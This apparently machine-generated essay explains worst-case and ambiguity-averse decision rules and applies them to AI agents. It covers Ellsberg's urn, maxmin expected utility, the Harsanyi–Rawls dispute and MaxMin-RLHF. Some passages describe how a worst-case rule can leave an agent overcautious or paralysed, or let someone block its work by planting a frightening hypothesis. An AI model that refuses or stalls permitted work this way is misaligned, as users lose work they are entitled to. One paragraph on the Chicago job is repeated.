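# Should advanced AI agents follow ambiguity-averse or worst-case decision rules?

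## Risk, unknown probabilities and the worst-case rule

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, which can be a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it does not know what its actions will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. The agent puts a number on how good each outcome would be, puts a probability on each outcome, and takes the action with the highest average. Critics reply that sometimes nobody has these numbers. Under the best-known alternative, the agent considers a range of probability estimates and judges each action by the estimate under which it does worst.

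Economists, statisticians and philosophers worked out both answers with human choosers in mind. People who build AI agents, programs that act on their own over long tasks, for instance by changing code or moving money, now face the same choice. These agents run into situations that nobody prepared them for, and some of their mistakes are hard to undo. A worst-case rule seems like a natural safeguard, but it also seems likely to produce an agent that never does anything useful. Which impression is right depends a lot on the exact rule, so the definitions come first.

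### Expected utility and Ellsberg's urn

An expected-utility maximiser holds one probability distribution p over the possible states of the world. Write u(a, s) for the utility of taking action a when the state is s. The agent scores each action by

EU(a, p) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states, and it takes the action with the highest score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing good means to whatever ends one has.

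Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's software has written an untested change. Running the change is worth 100 if it is safe and −200 if it is unsafe. Asking a person first is worth 40 either way, because checking takes time but the person can always salvage part of the benefit. Doing nothing is worth 0. If q is the chance that the change is unsafe, running it has an expected utility of 100(1 − q) − 200q, or 100 − 300q. If the agent's best estimate of q is 0.15, running the change scores 55 and asking scores 40, so an expected-utility maximiser runs it. It would switch to asking only if its estimate rose above 0.20.

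The 0.15 probability of failure could be the failure rate over ten thousand similar changes, or it could be a hunch, with the evidence compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.40. In a one-off choice like this, the expected-utility score is 55 in both cases.

Economists call the first situation risk and the second ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic argument that the difference matters for choice in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or $100 if it is black? In a separate choice, would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow?

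Many people choose red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Both times they take the bet whose odds they know (1/3 and 2/3), a pattern called ambiguity aversion. No single set of probabilities supports both answers, though each seems sensible on its own. Preferring red to black means P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first answer. The two answers also violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom of expected-utility theory. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same on some outcome (here, yellow), that payoff should not affect the choice between them.

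Risk aversion can't explain the pattern. A risk-averse person prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100, which expected-utility theory explains by letting each extra dollar add less utility than the one before. But every bet on the urn pays either $100 or nothing, so the contradiction remains whatever utilities you assign to those two amounts, as long as $100 is better.

Ellsberg argued that ambiguity depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is, and whether it all points the same way. Ambiguity therefore comes in degrees, and even a large amount of data can leave it high if the data conflict or come from cases unlike the one at hand.

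### The rules

The simplest cautious rule throws probabilities away altogether. Maximin looks at each action's worst outcome and takes the action for which

min over s of u(a, s)

is highest. Running the change could yield −200, so the agent asks. If there is nobody to ask, it does nothing. A failure chance of one in a million would give the same result, because the rule never looks at the chance. Maximin also fails to explain the urn: all four bets have the same worst outcome, $0, so the rule is indifferent between them.

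Maxmin expected utility is less drastic. The agent keeps a hypothesis set C, which contains every probability distribution it takes seriously. It computes an action's expected utility under each of them and scores the action by the lowest:

min over p in C of EU(a, p)

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave axioms for the rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They motivated it with an Ellsberg urn: someone with too little information to settle on one probability distribution treats several as possible and, disliking the uncertainty, judges each bet by its lowest expected utility among them. They also tied the rule to earlier work by the statistician Abraham Wald, who recommended a minimax rule for problems where the experimenter has no prior distribution. If the chance of black can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and the prize is worth one unit of utility, the four bets on the urn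 score 1/3 (red), 0 (black), 1/3 (red or yellow) and 2/3 (black or yellow). The rule therefore ranks red above black, and black or yellow above red or yellow, which matches both of the common answers.

For the untested change, C contains every q between 0.05 and 0.40. Running the change scores 85 at the most favorable q and −20 at the least favorable, so its maxmin score is −20. The agent therefore asks, or does nothing if it can't ask.

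Several rules sit between this and plain expected utility. Alpha-maxmin mixes the worst case with the best:

α · min over p in C of EU(a, p) + (1 − α) · max over p in C of EU(a, p)

Here α is the weight on the worst case, as in Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead uses α for the weight on the best case. Running the change scores 85 − 105α. The agent runs it if α is below about 0.43 and asks otherwise. If it can't ask, it runs the change for any α below about 0.81.

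Ellsberg himself preferred to mix the worst case with the best estimate, with a weight ρ for how far the agent trusts that estimate:

ρ · EU(a, best estimate) + (1 − ρ) · min over p in C of EU(a, p)

Running now scores 75ρ − 20, so the agent needs ρ above 0.8 before it will run the change without asking.

An agent with smooth ambiguity preferences assigns a second-order probability μ(p) to each p in C and chooses the action a that maximises Σ μ(p) · φ(EU(a, p)). The function φ is concave, so low expected utilities count for more. For example, suppose μ puts weight 5/7 on q = 0.05 and 2/7 on q = 0.40, which averages to 0.15, and φ multiplies expected losses by four. Running then scores about 38, slightly less than asking.

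Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed, asks a different question: how much could the agent fall short of the best thing it could have done? It takes the action with the smallest value of

max over p in C of [ max over b of EU(b, p) − EU(a, p) ]

where b ranges over all the available actions. If q is 0.40, asking was the best option, and running falls 60 short of it. If q is 0.05, running was best, and asking falls 45 short while doing nothing falls 85 short. The smallest of these maximum shortfalls is 45, so the agent asks. Take asking away and the comparison changes. Running now falls at most 20 short, since the only alternative is worth 0, and doing nothing still falls 85 short. The agent runs the change.

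Minimax regret is cautious in an unusual way, because it counts a missed opportunity as a loss and its score for each option depends on the other options available. It isn't even ambiguity-averse in the urn example. It ranks a bet on red and a bet on black equally, because the expected payoff of each can fall short of the other's by at most a third of the prize.

| Rule | Run | Ask | Do nothing | Choice | Choice if it cannot ask |
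|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, q = 0.15 | 55 | 40 | 0 | Run | Run |
| Maximin | −200 | 40 | 0 | Ask | Do nothing |
| Maxmin expected utility | −20 | 40 | 0 | Ask | Do nothing |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 32.5 | 40 | 0 | Ask | Run |
| Ellsberg's mixture, ρ = 0.5 | 17.5 | 40 | 0 | Ask | Run |
| Smooth ambiguity, as above | 38 | 40 | 0 | Ask | Run |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 60 | 45 | 85 | Ask | Run |

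At these settings, the agent asks under every rule except expected utility. Those rules lead to different choices only when there is nobody to ask, and then the agent refrains from acting only under the two strictest. Different payoffs would change the table, but these results clearly depend heavily on a decent safe option being available.

Another rule, the unanimity rule, ranks one action above another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in C. Asking ranks above doing nothing because it has the higher expected utility for every q. Asking and running are unranked, because running is better when q is below 0.20 and worse when q is above it. Hill notes that few people dispute the rankings this rule does give. The difficulty is how to choose between unranked actions, and maxmin expected utility is one way to do so.

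### Does the worst case get counted twice?

A defender of expected utility would object that the estimate of 0.15 already includes the possibility that the change is much more dangerous than it looks, so there is no reason to weigh that possibility again. Ellsberg has a critic raise this objection, and his cautious chooser replies that the best available estimate can still be poor. When the stakes are high and the estimate is unreliable, the chooser wants actions whose expected value doesn't vary much across the plausible range of probabilities, provided they don't give up too much expected value on the best estimate.

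In the software example, asking is worth 40 whatever q is, while running is worth anything from −20 to 85. Asking gives up 15 points if q is 0.15, and running gives up 60 if q is 0.40. This makes asking look attractive, but it doesn't refute the critic, who will say that comparing the two losses requires considering how likely each is. Ellsberg thought neither side had a compelling argument, and admitted that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised doubts in his own mind.

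He also acknowledged that a rule that penalises ambiguity tends to favour the status quo, because people usually think they know the odds of carrying on as before. They can be wrong about that. Suppose the untested change is a repair, and leaving the software alone could have an expected value as low as −50. A maxmin agent that can't ask compares that with −20 for the change, and runs the change. The rule favours whichever option has the least bad worst case, so it favours inaction only when someone has assigned inaction a better worst case than the alternative.

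### The hypothesis set decides how cautious the rule is

The range from 0.05 to 0.40 has so far been arbitrary, but it determines the result. With the lower end fixed at 0.05, the maxmin agent runs the change without asking if the upper end is below 0.20, as the expected-utility maximiser does. Above 0.20 it asks. If it can't ask, it runs the change as long as the upper end is below one third. The minimax-regret agent runs the change for upper ends up to 0.35 when a person is available, and up to about 0.62 when no one is. Maxmin expected utility reduces to expected utility when the set contains a single distribution, and to maximin when it contains every q from 0 to 1.

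Hill reports the general result that, of two maxmin agents with the same utilities, one is more ambiguity-averse than the other exactly when its set of probability distributions contains the other's. You can therefore predict very little about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it uses a worst-case rule unless you also know which distributions are in its set.

If the set of probabilities includes everything the agent can't rule out, the worst-case rule can lead it to choose an option that will almost certainly fail over one it knows nothing about. Hill discusses the standard objection, which uses an urn of black and white balls. If the agent knows nothing about the mix, the chance of drawing black could be anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent using maxmin expected utility would then rather bet on black from an urn it knows holds one black ball and 99 white ones. The result is worse in software.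 The agent scores running an untested change it knows nothing about at −200, and running a change it knows to be unsafe 99 times in 100 at −197. If it must run one of them, it picks the second.

The usual defence is that the set of probabilities should represent what the agent believes, which can be narrower than what the evidence strictly permits. This is reasonable, but someone has to narrow the set, and Hill points out that a narrow set can reflect either more information or a higher tolerance for uncertainty. Maxmin expected utility does not distinguish between them. This is a practical problem for designers, because an engineer who estimates failure rates and a manager who decides how cautious the agent should be would both end up editing the same range of numbers.

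Smooth ambiguity preferences represent beliefs with μ and caution with φ, and this separation is one reason for their popularity. Hill instead favours a nested family of probability sets, with larger sets for larger stakes. For a change worth +1 or −2, with asking worth 0.4, the agent might use a loss probability of 0.10 to 0.19. For the one worth +100 or −200, it might use 0.05 to 0.40. It would run the small change, whose worst-case expected value is 0.43, and ask about the big one. With a single fixed set, it would have to treat both the same way, since dividing every payoff by 100 doesn't change the ranking. None of these models has replaced the others. *Higher-Order Ambiguity Attitudes* (Aygün, Laeven and Stadje, 2025) still lists both maxmin expected utility and smooth ambiguity among the canonical models.

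### Four questions about such an agent

In the example, the agent with a worst-case rule asks before it does something dangerous, which is what most people would want. It asks because the set contains the danger and because asking has a good guaranteed value. If either condition fails, the rule may no longer make the agent safer.

With nobody to ask, the maxmin agent stopped working on the change altogether. An agent that can imagine every action leading to disaster might stop working on everything.

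Even an agent that keeps working may be too conservative. If the true failure rate is 0.15, the agent loses an average of 15 points each time it asks for permission, and an agent that handles thousands of changes repeats that loss thousands of times.

The worst-case rule can be exploited. Someone who wants to block a change only has to get one sufficiently frightening hypothesis into the set the agent considers, without showing that the change is probably unsafe.

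## The dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls

In the 1970s the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls argued about whether a worst-case rule would paralyse anyone who followed it. They were considering how people should arrange a whole society. Both thought you could learn what justice requires by asking what a rational person would choose without knowing which place in the society they would occupy. Harsanyi thought this person would maximise expected utility, while Rawls thought they would make the worst place as good as possible.

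### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi published his argument in 1953 and extended it in 1955. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, restated it with the example of a millionaire who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a badly paid official. Nobody would call that a moral judgement. It would become one if he had to choose between the two systems with the same chance of landing in every position. In a society of n people with utilities U₁ to Uₙ, each position then has probability 1/n, and the expected utility of joining is

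(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

This is the society's average utility. An expected-utility maximiser who could turn out to be anyone therefore picks the society with the highest average, and so is a kind of utilitarian.

Here are three invented societies, each divided into equal thirds:

| Society | Worst-off third | Middle third | Best-off third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 | 115 | 60 |
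| B | 30 | 50 | 85 | 55 |
| C | 35 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

Harsanyi's chooser joins A. A chooser using maximin joins C, even though moving from B to C leaves the average person 15 points worse off and the worst-off third only 5 points better off.

The 1955 paper also contained a theorem that does without the imaginary choice. It assumes that each person's preferences over gambles with known probabilities fit expected utility, and that the moral judge's preferences do too. It also assumes the Pareto principle: if some people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the judge prefers it as well. It follows that the judge's utility W must be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

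W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where every weight a is positive. If the judge must also treat people alike, the weights can be made equal.

*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* (Ben West, 2020) illustrates the argument with two people. A coin toss decides which of them gets 2 units of utility while the other gets 0. Each expects 1 unit, so each is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 1. If both are indifferent, the judge must be too. A judge who doesn't care which of them gets the 2 must also value the toss exactly as much as either outcome. So 2 for one person and 0 for the other is as good as 1 each, and equality has no value of its own.

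Economists have questioned whether assumptions this mild can support such a strong conclusion. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain an objection by the economist Amartya Sen. The axioms describe how a person ranks gambles, and cubing every gamble's score leaves the ranking unchanged. So the axioms don't establish that U measures how well off the person is, which is what a utilitarian wants to add up. Mongin and Pivato think further axioms could establish this.

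Harsanyi's arguments face a more serious problem under ambiguity, because both need known probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that neither extends well to cases where people must supply their own. Without a reason to make the chances equal, there are as many "impartial" answers as there are probability distributions. The theorem extends even less well, because if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, a judge who respects the Pareto principle generally can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

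Suppose Ann is 90% sure it will rain and Ben is 90% sure it won't. A bet moves 10 units of utility from Ben to Ann if it rains, and from Ann to Ben if it stays dry. Each of them expects to gain 8, so the Pareto principle requires the judge to favour the bet. But a judge who weighs them equally is indifferent, whatever the chance of rain, because one person's gain always equals the other's loss. An AI agent that works for a team would face the same conflict whenever the members disagreed about how likely a change was to fail.

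### When Rawls thought maximin made sense

In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) calls his version of the imaginary choice the original position. The people in it choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or values, and with no idea of the odds. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only where they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

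He described these principles as the maximin solution to the problem of justice. He also wrote that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". Following the economist William Fellner, he gave three features of a situation that make the rule plausible:

1. The chooser has reason to sharply discount any estimate of the probabilities.
2. The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
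3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree, and Rawls thought they do in the original position. The veil of ignorance removes any basis for estimating odds. His principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, including liberties that nobody would want to risk for more money. A utilitarian society might restrict those liberties or even allow slavery.

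Rawls illustrated maximin with a small table of gains and losses. Depending on circumstances, one decision yields −$700, $800 or $1,200, another yields −$800, $700 or $1,400, and the last yields $500, $600 or $800. Maximin selects the last, but so does an agent that gives the three circumstances equal chances and maximises expected money, since the averages are about $433, $433 and $633. Rawls only meant to show how the rule works, but his example also shows that a maximin choice that looks sensible can easily be one that expected utility would recommend too.

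Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of occupying each position in society. Rawls replied that nothing in the original position supports those probabilities. They come from the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no evidence, and so treats a coin we know nothing about the same as one that long experience has shown to be fair. He thought people would be unwilling to stake their descendants' prospects on such probabilities.

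Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, answered that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If someone is offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, choosing the first bet implicitly treats the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half, and choosing the second treats it as at most one half. He argued that someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain, and can't escape blame for a foolish choice by saying they never assigned that outcome a probability.

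This works for a single bet, but no single probability distribution fits the pair of common answers to Ellsberg's urn. Harsanyi would have to call at least one of those answers irrational, and he relied on the axioms of expected utility for that judgment.

### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi's best-known objection to maximin uses no axioms. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there to take it, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome is a poor job if you stay and death if you go, so maximin requires you to stay, however good the Chicago job is and however safe the flight. Harsanyi added that a person who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

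An expected-utility maximiser can still be cautious here. If the Chicago job is better than the dull job by some amount, and dying is worse than the dull job by a million times that amount, the maximiser will fly only if the chance of a crash is below about one in a million.

This is a decisive objection to maximin as an everyday rule, but Rawls never proposed it as one. His conditions for using maximin exclude this case, because airlines' safety records give good estimates of the odds and you care a lot about getting the better job.

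Rawls's conditions for using maximin exclude this case, because airlines' safety records give good estimates of the odds of a crash and you care a lot about getting the better job.

Rawls gave a simpler example of the problem himself. One option yields 0 or n, and the other yields 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second. When n is 1,000, that means giving up a possible 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001, and Rawls agreed that at some point this becomes irrational. He replied that such choices don't arise when people design the basic structure of a society, because the other principles of justice and the way economies work rule them out. Someone designing a general-purpose AI agent can't rely on this defence, because an agent that compares thousands of pairs of actions will sometimes find two whose worst cases are almost equal but whose benefits are very different.

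### The worst-off person and the worst possible state

Some of Harsanyi's other examples involve no uncertainty. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few more months with the drug. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off, although the otherwise healthy patient would benefit much more.

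Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of society rather than for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi reasonably called this defence inept, since a health service choosing between the patients who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill faces the same choice as the doctor, but for hundreds of thousands of people.

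More usefully, Rawls (1974) also replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* by distinguishing maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. He called them "two very different things" and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, quotes Rawls as also saying in 1974 that simply stipulating maximin reasoning in the original position would have been "no argument at all".

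The veil of ignorance turns a question about other people ("how badly off may the poorest be?") into a question about your own prospects ("what if I turn out to be the poorest?"), so the two are easy to confuse. For an AI agent, they are separate questions. Suppose a program has 100 users. An update is worth 5 to each user if it works for them and −100 if it breaks the program for them. Leaving the program alone is worth 0. One update will certainly break the program for two particular users. Another has a 2% chance of breaking it for everybody. Both have an average expected value of 2.9 per user.

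An agent that scores each update by the average user's utility in the worst possible state gives the first update 2.9 and the second −100, so it installs the first and refuses the second. An agent that scores each update by the worst-off user's expected utility gives the first −100 and the second 2.9, so it does the opposite. Arguments for helping the worst-off are therefore not arguments for caution about unknown probabilities.

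### A restricted rule for agents

Rawls's conditions can still be useful to a designer who only cares about uncertainty. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), written with environmental threats such as climate change in mind, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using them to decide when precaution should mean following maximin. He also required that the outcomes considered be realistic, so a merely imaginable disaster doesn't count.

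Suppose an agent is clearing disk space and finds an old database. Deleting it immediately is worth 100 if there is a backup and −10,000 if this is the only copy. Asking first is worth 95 either way. The agent has never seen this system before and has no good estimate of the chance that a backup exists. It loses very little by waiting, and permanently losing the data would be intolerable. All three conditions hold and a missing backup is a realistic danger, so the agent should ask.

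Most work doesn't meet Rawls's conditions. An agent that corrects spelling in a document, or edits code that it can test and restore, often has a decent record of past failures to go on and can undo its mistakes. Even the untested change from the previous section doesn't meet the conditions. Running it could be worth 100 and asking is worth only 40, so the agent could gain a lot above the guaranteed minimum. Asking may still be the right choice, but Rawls's conditions don't justify it.

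They also fail when no option is safe. If the disk is about to fill up and bring down a hospital's records system, and nobody is available to answer, doing nothing has an intolerable outcome too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* discusses the opposite failure, in which more than one option is tolerable. Rawls came to accept that the maximin rule alone could not establish the difference principle, because a society that maximised average utility but also protected basic liberties and a decent minimum income would have only outcomes that people could live with. He therefore needed other arguments against such a society, mainly about reciprocity and self-respect.

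Harsanyi replied to all such restrictions that maximin gives reasonable advice only when expected utility gives nearly the same advice. The database example fits his claim quite well. An expected-utility maximiser would also ask before deleting, unless it put the chance of a missing backup below about 1 in 2,000. So the restricted rule changes the agent's behaviour only when the agent is extremely confident that deletion is safe.

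That could still matter a great deal, because the restricted rule would protect users from an agent that is wrong one time in a hundred when it puts a chance at 1 in 10,000. A well-calibrated agent, one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, could safely act on such an estimate. But the protection depends on who applies the rule's conditions. An agent that is too sure there is a backup may be just as sure that its estimate is reliable, and then it won't invoke the rule. It would be safer for the designers to list in advance the kinds of action, such as permanent deletion, that always require permission. Gardiner's realism requirement needs similar care, because deciding which dangers are realistic takes a rough judgement of probability.

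### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) explains the rule behind it, risk-weighted expected utility. The rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less, so bad outcomes count for more.

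Take society B from the table above. Everyone gets at least 30, two thirds of people get at least 20 more, and one third get a further 35. With r(p) = p², its score is

30 + (4/9) · 20 + (1/9) · 35 ≈ 42.8

Society A scores about 35.6 and society C about 37.8, so this chooser picks B, which neither Harsanyi's chooser nor the maximin chooser picks. In effect, the worst-off third gets five ninths of the weight, the middle third gets three ninths and the best-off third gets one ninth.

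Buchak applied the rule to the original position in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). She argued that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should take the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This gives priority to people who are relatively badly off without letting their smallest gain outweigh everything else. The rule also permits the flight to Chicago. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance of a crash counts as roughly two in a million, which would deter few travellers.

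All of this requires probabilities, so it is a theory of risk and doesn't by itself give a rule for choosing under ambiguity. Buchak treats attitudes to risk and to ambiguity as independent, and combines them by replacing the expected utilities in alpha-maxmin with risk-weighted scores. Rawls conceded that the more risk-averse the people in the original position are, the closer the average-utility principle comes to the difference principle, at least for economic benefits.

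### What people choose behind a veil

Experimenters have put people in simplified versions of the original position. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, had small groups of students discuss principles for distributing income and try to agree on one. The students knew their pay would depend on the principle and on an income class they would draw at random afterwards. They could choose to maximise the lowest income, the average, or the average subject to a limit, such as a guaranteed minimum. Most groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income. With a minimum of 25, they would choose society B in the table above.

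Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, asked a similar question about an AI assistant. In five studies, 2,508 participants played a game in which group members harvested trees from fields of unequal quality. They chose whether the assistant should maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off member. Participants who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off member more often than those who did. Participants who didn't know also cited fairness more often to explain their choices, and were more likely to stand by those choices after learning their position. Attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the difference in choices between the two groups.

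The two experiments offered different options, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The students could choose a compromise, and did, while the people in the harvesting game had to choose between favoring the total and favoring the worst-off. Neither experiment supports maximin as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. If the people in the harvesting game chose out of fairness rather than fear of a bad draw, their choices are evidence of how people want an assistant to treat a group, but little evidence of how cautious it should be when it doesn't know the odds.

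### Training a model for its worst-served users

Developers can build concern for the worst-off directly into a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. With a single reward model, a minority whose tastes differ from everyone else's can have almost no influence.

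Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort the people who gave feedback into groups with similar preferences and learn a reward model for each group. They then train the language model to maximise

min over g of R(g)

where R(g) is the average reward that group g's model gives to the answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. This is maximin across people. In their experiments, it raised the rate at which answers satisfied minority groups by more than 33% compared with ordinary RLHF, without making the majority worse off.

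An improvement like that can come without a tradeoff because ordinary RLHF, which uses one reward model for everybody, may not serve the average user very well either. But this isn't guaranteed, because given the same group reward models, maximin can at best match the average reward of a policy trained to maximise that average.

Suppose 90% of users like short answers and 10% like long ones. Short answers score 80 with the majority and 20 with the minority, for an average of 74. Slightly longer answers score 75 and 45, for an average of 72. Medium-length answers score 50 with both. Maximin selects the medium-length answers, which give each majority user 25 points less than the slightly longer ones and each minority user 5 points more. A rule that maximised the average subject to a minimum score of 40 would select the slightly longer answers.

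Deciding who is worst off is also a problem, because comparisons between answers show how much more a group likes one answer than another but don't fix a zero point. Adding 40 to every score from the minority's reward model leaves the preferences it predicts unchanged, but the three kinds of answer now have minimum scores of 60, 75 and 50, so maximin selects the slightly longer answers instead. Maximising the average would give the same result before and after the change, although it would be sensitive to stretching one group's scale. The preference data can't determine which scores mean that different groups are equally well served, so anyone training a model for its worst-served users has to decide that first.

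## What the axioms give and take away

Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. Harsanyi thought at least one of the common answers to Ellsberg's urn had to be irrational, because together they break these axioms. A defender of worst-case rules has to reject at least one axiom and accept the consequences.

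### Why the urn breaks the sure-thing principle

Savage defends the sure-thing principle by arguing that when two bets pay the same on yellow, that payoff shouldn't affect your choice between them. If you draw a yellow ball, you get the same amount from either bet, and if you draw any other color, you don't receive the yellow payoff.

But the yellow payoff matters to someone who wants to know the odds. If the bet on black also pays on yellow, the chance of winning is exactly 2/3, because fewer black balls means more yellow ones. Economists call this hedging: the uncertainty in one payoff offsets the uncertainty in the other. Under the sure-thing principle, hedging has no value.

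Later theorists mostly use a close relative, the independence axiom. Suppose a roulette wheel with known odds gives you bet f with probability α and bet h otherwise. Write this mixture as αf + (1 − α)h, and write f ≽ g for "f is at least as good as g". The axiom requires that

f ≽ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h

for every bet h and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Expected utility follows from this and three milder axioms. The agent must rank all its options consistently, its strict preferences must survive small enough changes in the odds (continuity), and it must like f at least as much as g if f does at least as well in every state (monotonicity). As *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) points out, such an agent treats its own probability estimate as if it were an objective probability, even when the true odds are unknown.

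### The Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose theorem appeared in a journal in 1989, kept the three milder axioms and replaced independence with two weaker conditions:

- **Certainty independence:** the equivalence above has to hold only when h is constant, meaning that it pays the same in every state.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.

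They proved that preferences satisfy these five axioms exactly when maxmin expected utility represents them for some utility function u and some closed, convex set C of probability distributions. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its preferences determine C uniquely.

The axiom is restricted to constant bets because a constant can't hedge anything. Suppose a fault has one of two causes, and an agent has a patch for each. The right patch repairs all 100 servers and the wrong one repairs none. If the agent knows nothing about which cause is responsible, each patch repairs 0 servers in the worst case. Installing each patch on half the servers repairs 50 for certain, so a maxmin agent strictly prefers the split. Independence would require an agent that is indifferent between the two patches to be indifferent between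 either patch and the split.

The agent can no longer judge its decisions one at a time and add up the scores. Nate Soares, a researcher on the theory of ideal agents, gave an example in a 2014 series of essays that ended with *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule* (MMEU is maxmin expected utility). A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. For 50 cents you can buy a ticket that pays $1.10 on heads, or one that pays $1.10 on tails. Each ticket loses 6 cents on average at its least favourable probability, so a maxmin agent refuses either one alone. But it buys the two together, because the pair earns 10 cents for certain. If two parts of a software system each considered one ticket, both would refuse, because one would assume a 0.4 chance of heads and the other a 0.6 chance.

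Nehring (2016) warns against concluding that anyone who chooses this way has a set of probability distributions in their head. A representation theorem describes a class of behaviour compactly but doesn't explain it, and the choices Ellsberg described could just as well come from people handling their probabilities incoherently. The theorem also recovers C from a complete set of preferences, whereas a designer has to supply C before the agent has any preferences.

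### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that anyone who dislikes unknown odds can get rid of them with a coin. Take one urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, and another with 100 balls that are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. You win a prize if you name a colour and someone draws it from its urn. Many people would choose white, for a known 49% chance. Raiffa's advice is to flip a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. If the share of green balls is g, the chance of winning is

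½ · g + ½ · (1 − g) = ½

whatever g is, and 50% beats 49%.

This is a good argument against choosing white, but not against maxmin expected utility. A maxmin agent that can use the coin will use it, for the same reason that it splits the patches. For the coin to help, the agent must be free to choose the colour, which people facing Ellsberg's original questions were not, and must stick to the result. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent holds a bet on green with unknown odds and would rather switch to white, which is a problem about keeping to plans.

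Randomising also helps only if the options fail in opposite circumstances. If the agent has nobody to ask about the untested change from the first section, running it has a worst-case score of −20 and doing nothing scores 0. Flipping a coin between them has a worst-case score of −10, so the agent still does nothing.

People don't seem to reason as Raiffa advised. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) used these urns but first showed each participant two balls drawn with replacement from the green-and-yellow one. Participants chose in advance how to bet after every possible pair of draws. When the pair has one ball of each colour, either order is equally likely, so the order works as a fair coin. Betting on the colour drawn first then wins half the time, however many green balls the urn holds. Yet 17 of the 27 participants bet on white after a mixed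 pair in either order, which gave them a 49% chance of winning.

In total, 18 participants chose plans that another available plan beat for every mix of balls in the urn, except at the extremes, where the two could tie. Neither maxmin expected utility nor the other standard models of ambiguity aversion can explain this. The sample is small, but the result weakens one popular argument for worst-case rules, which is that they describe how sensible people choose with Ellsberg's urns.

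### In a single problem, some prior gives the same choice

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a much more general version of Raiffa's point in 1947, known as the complete class theorem. The economist David Pearce's version for finite problems is easier to state. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can randomise, then every action is either optimal for some probability distribution over the states or worse in every state than some randomised alternative.

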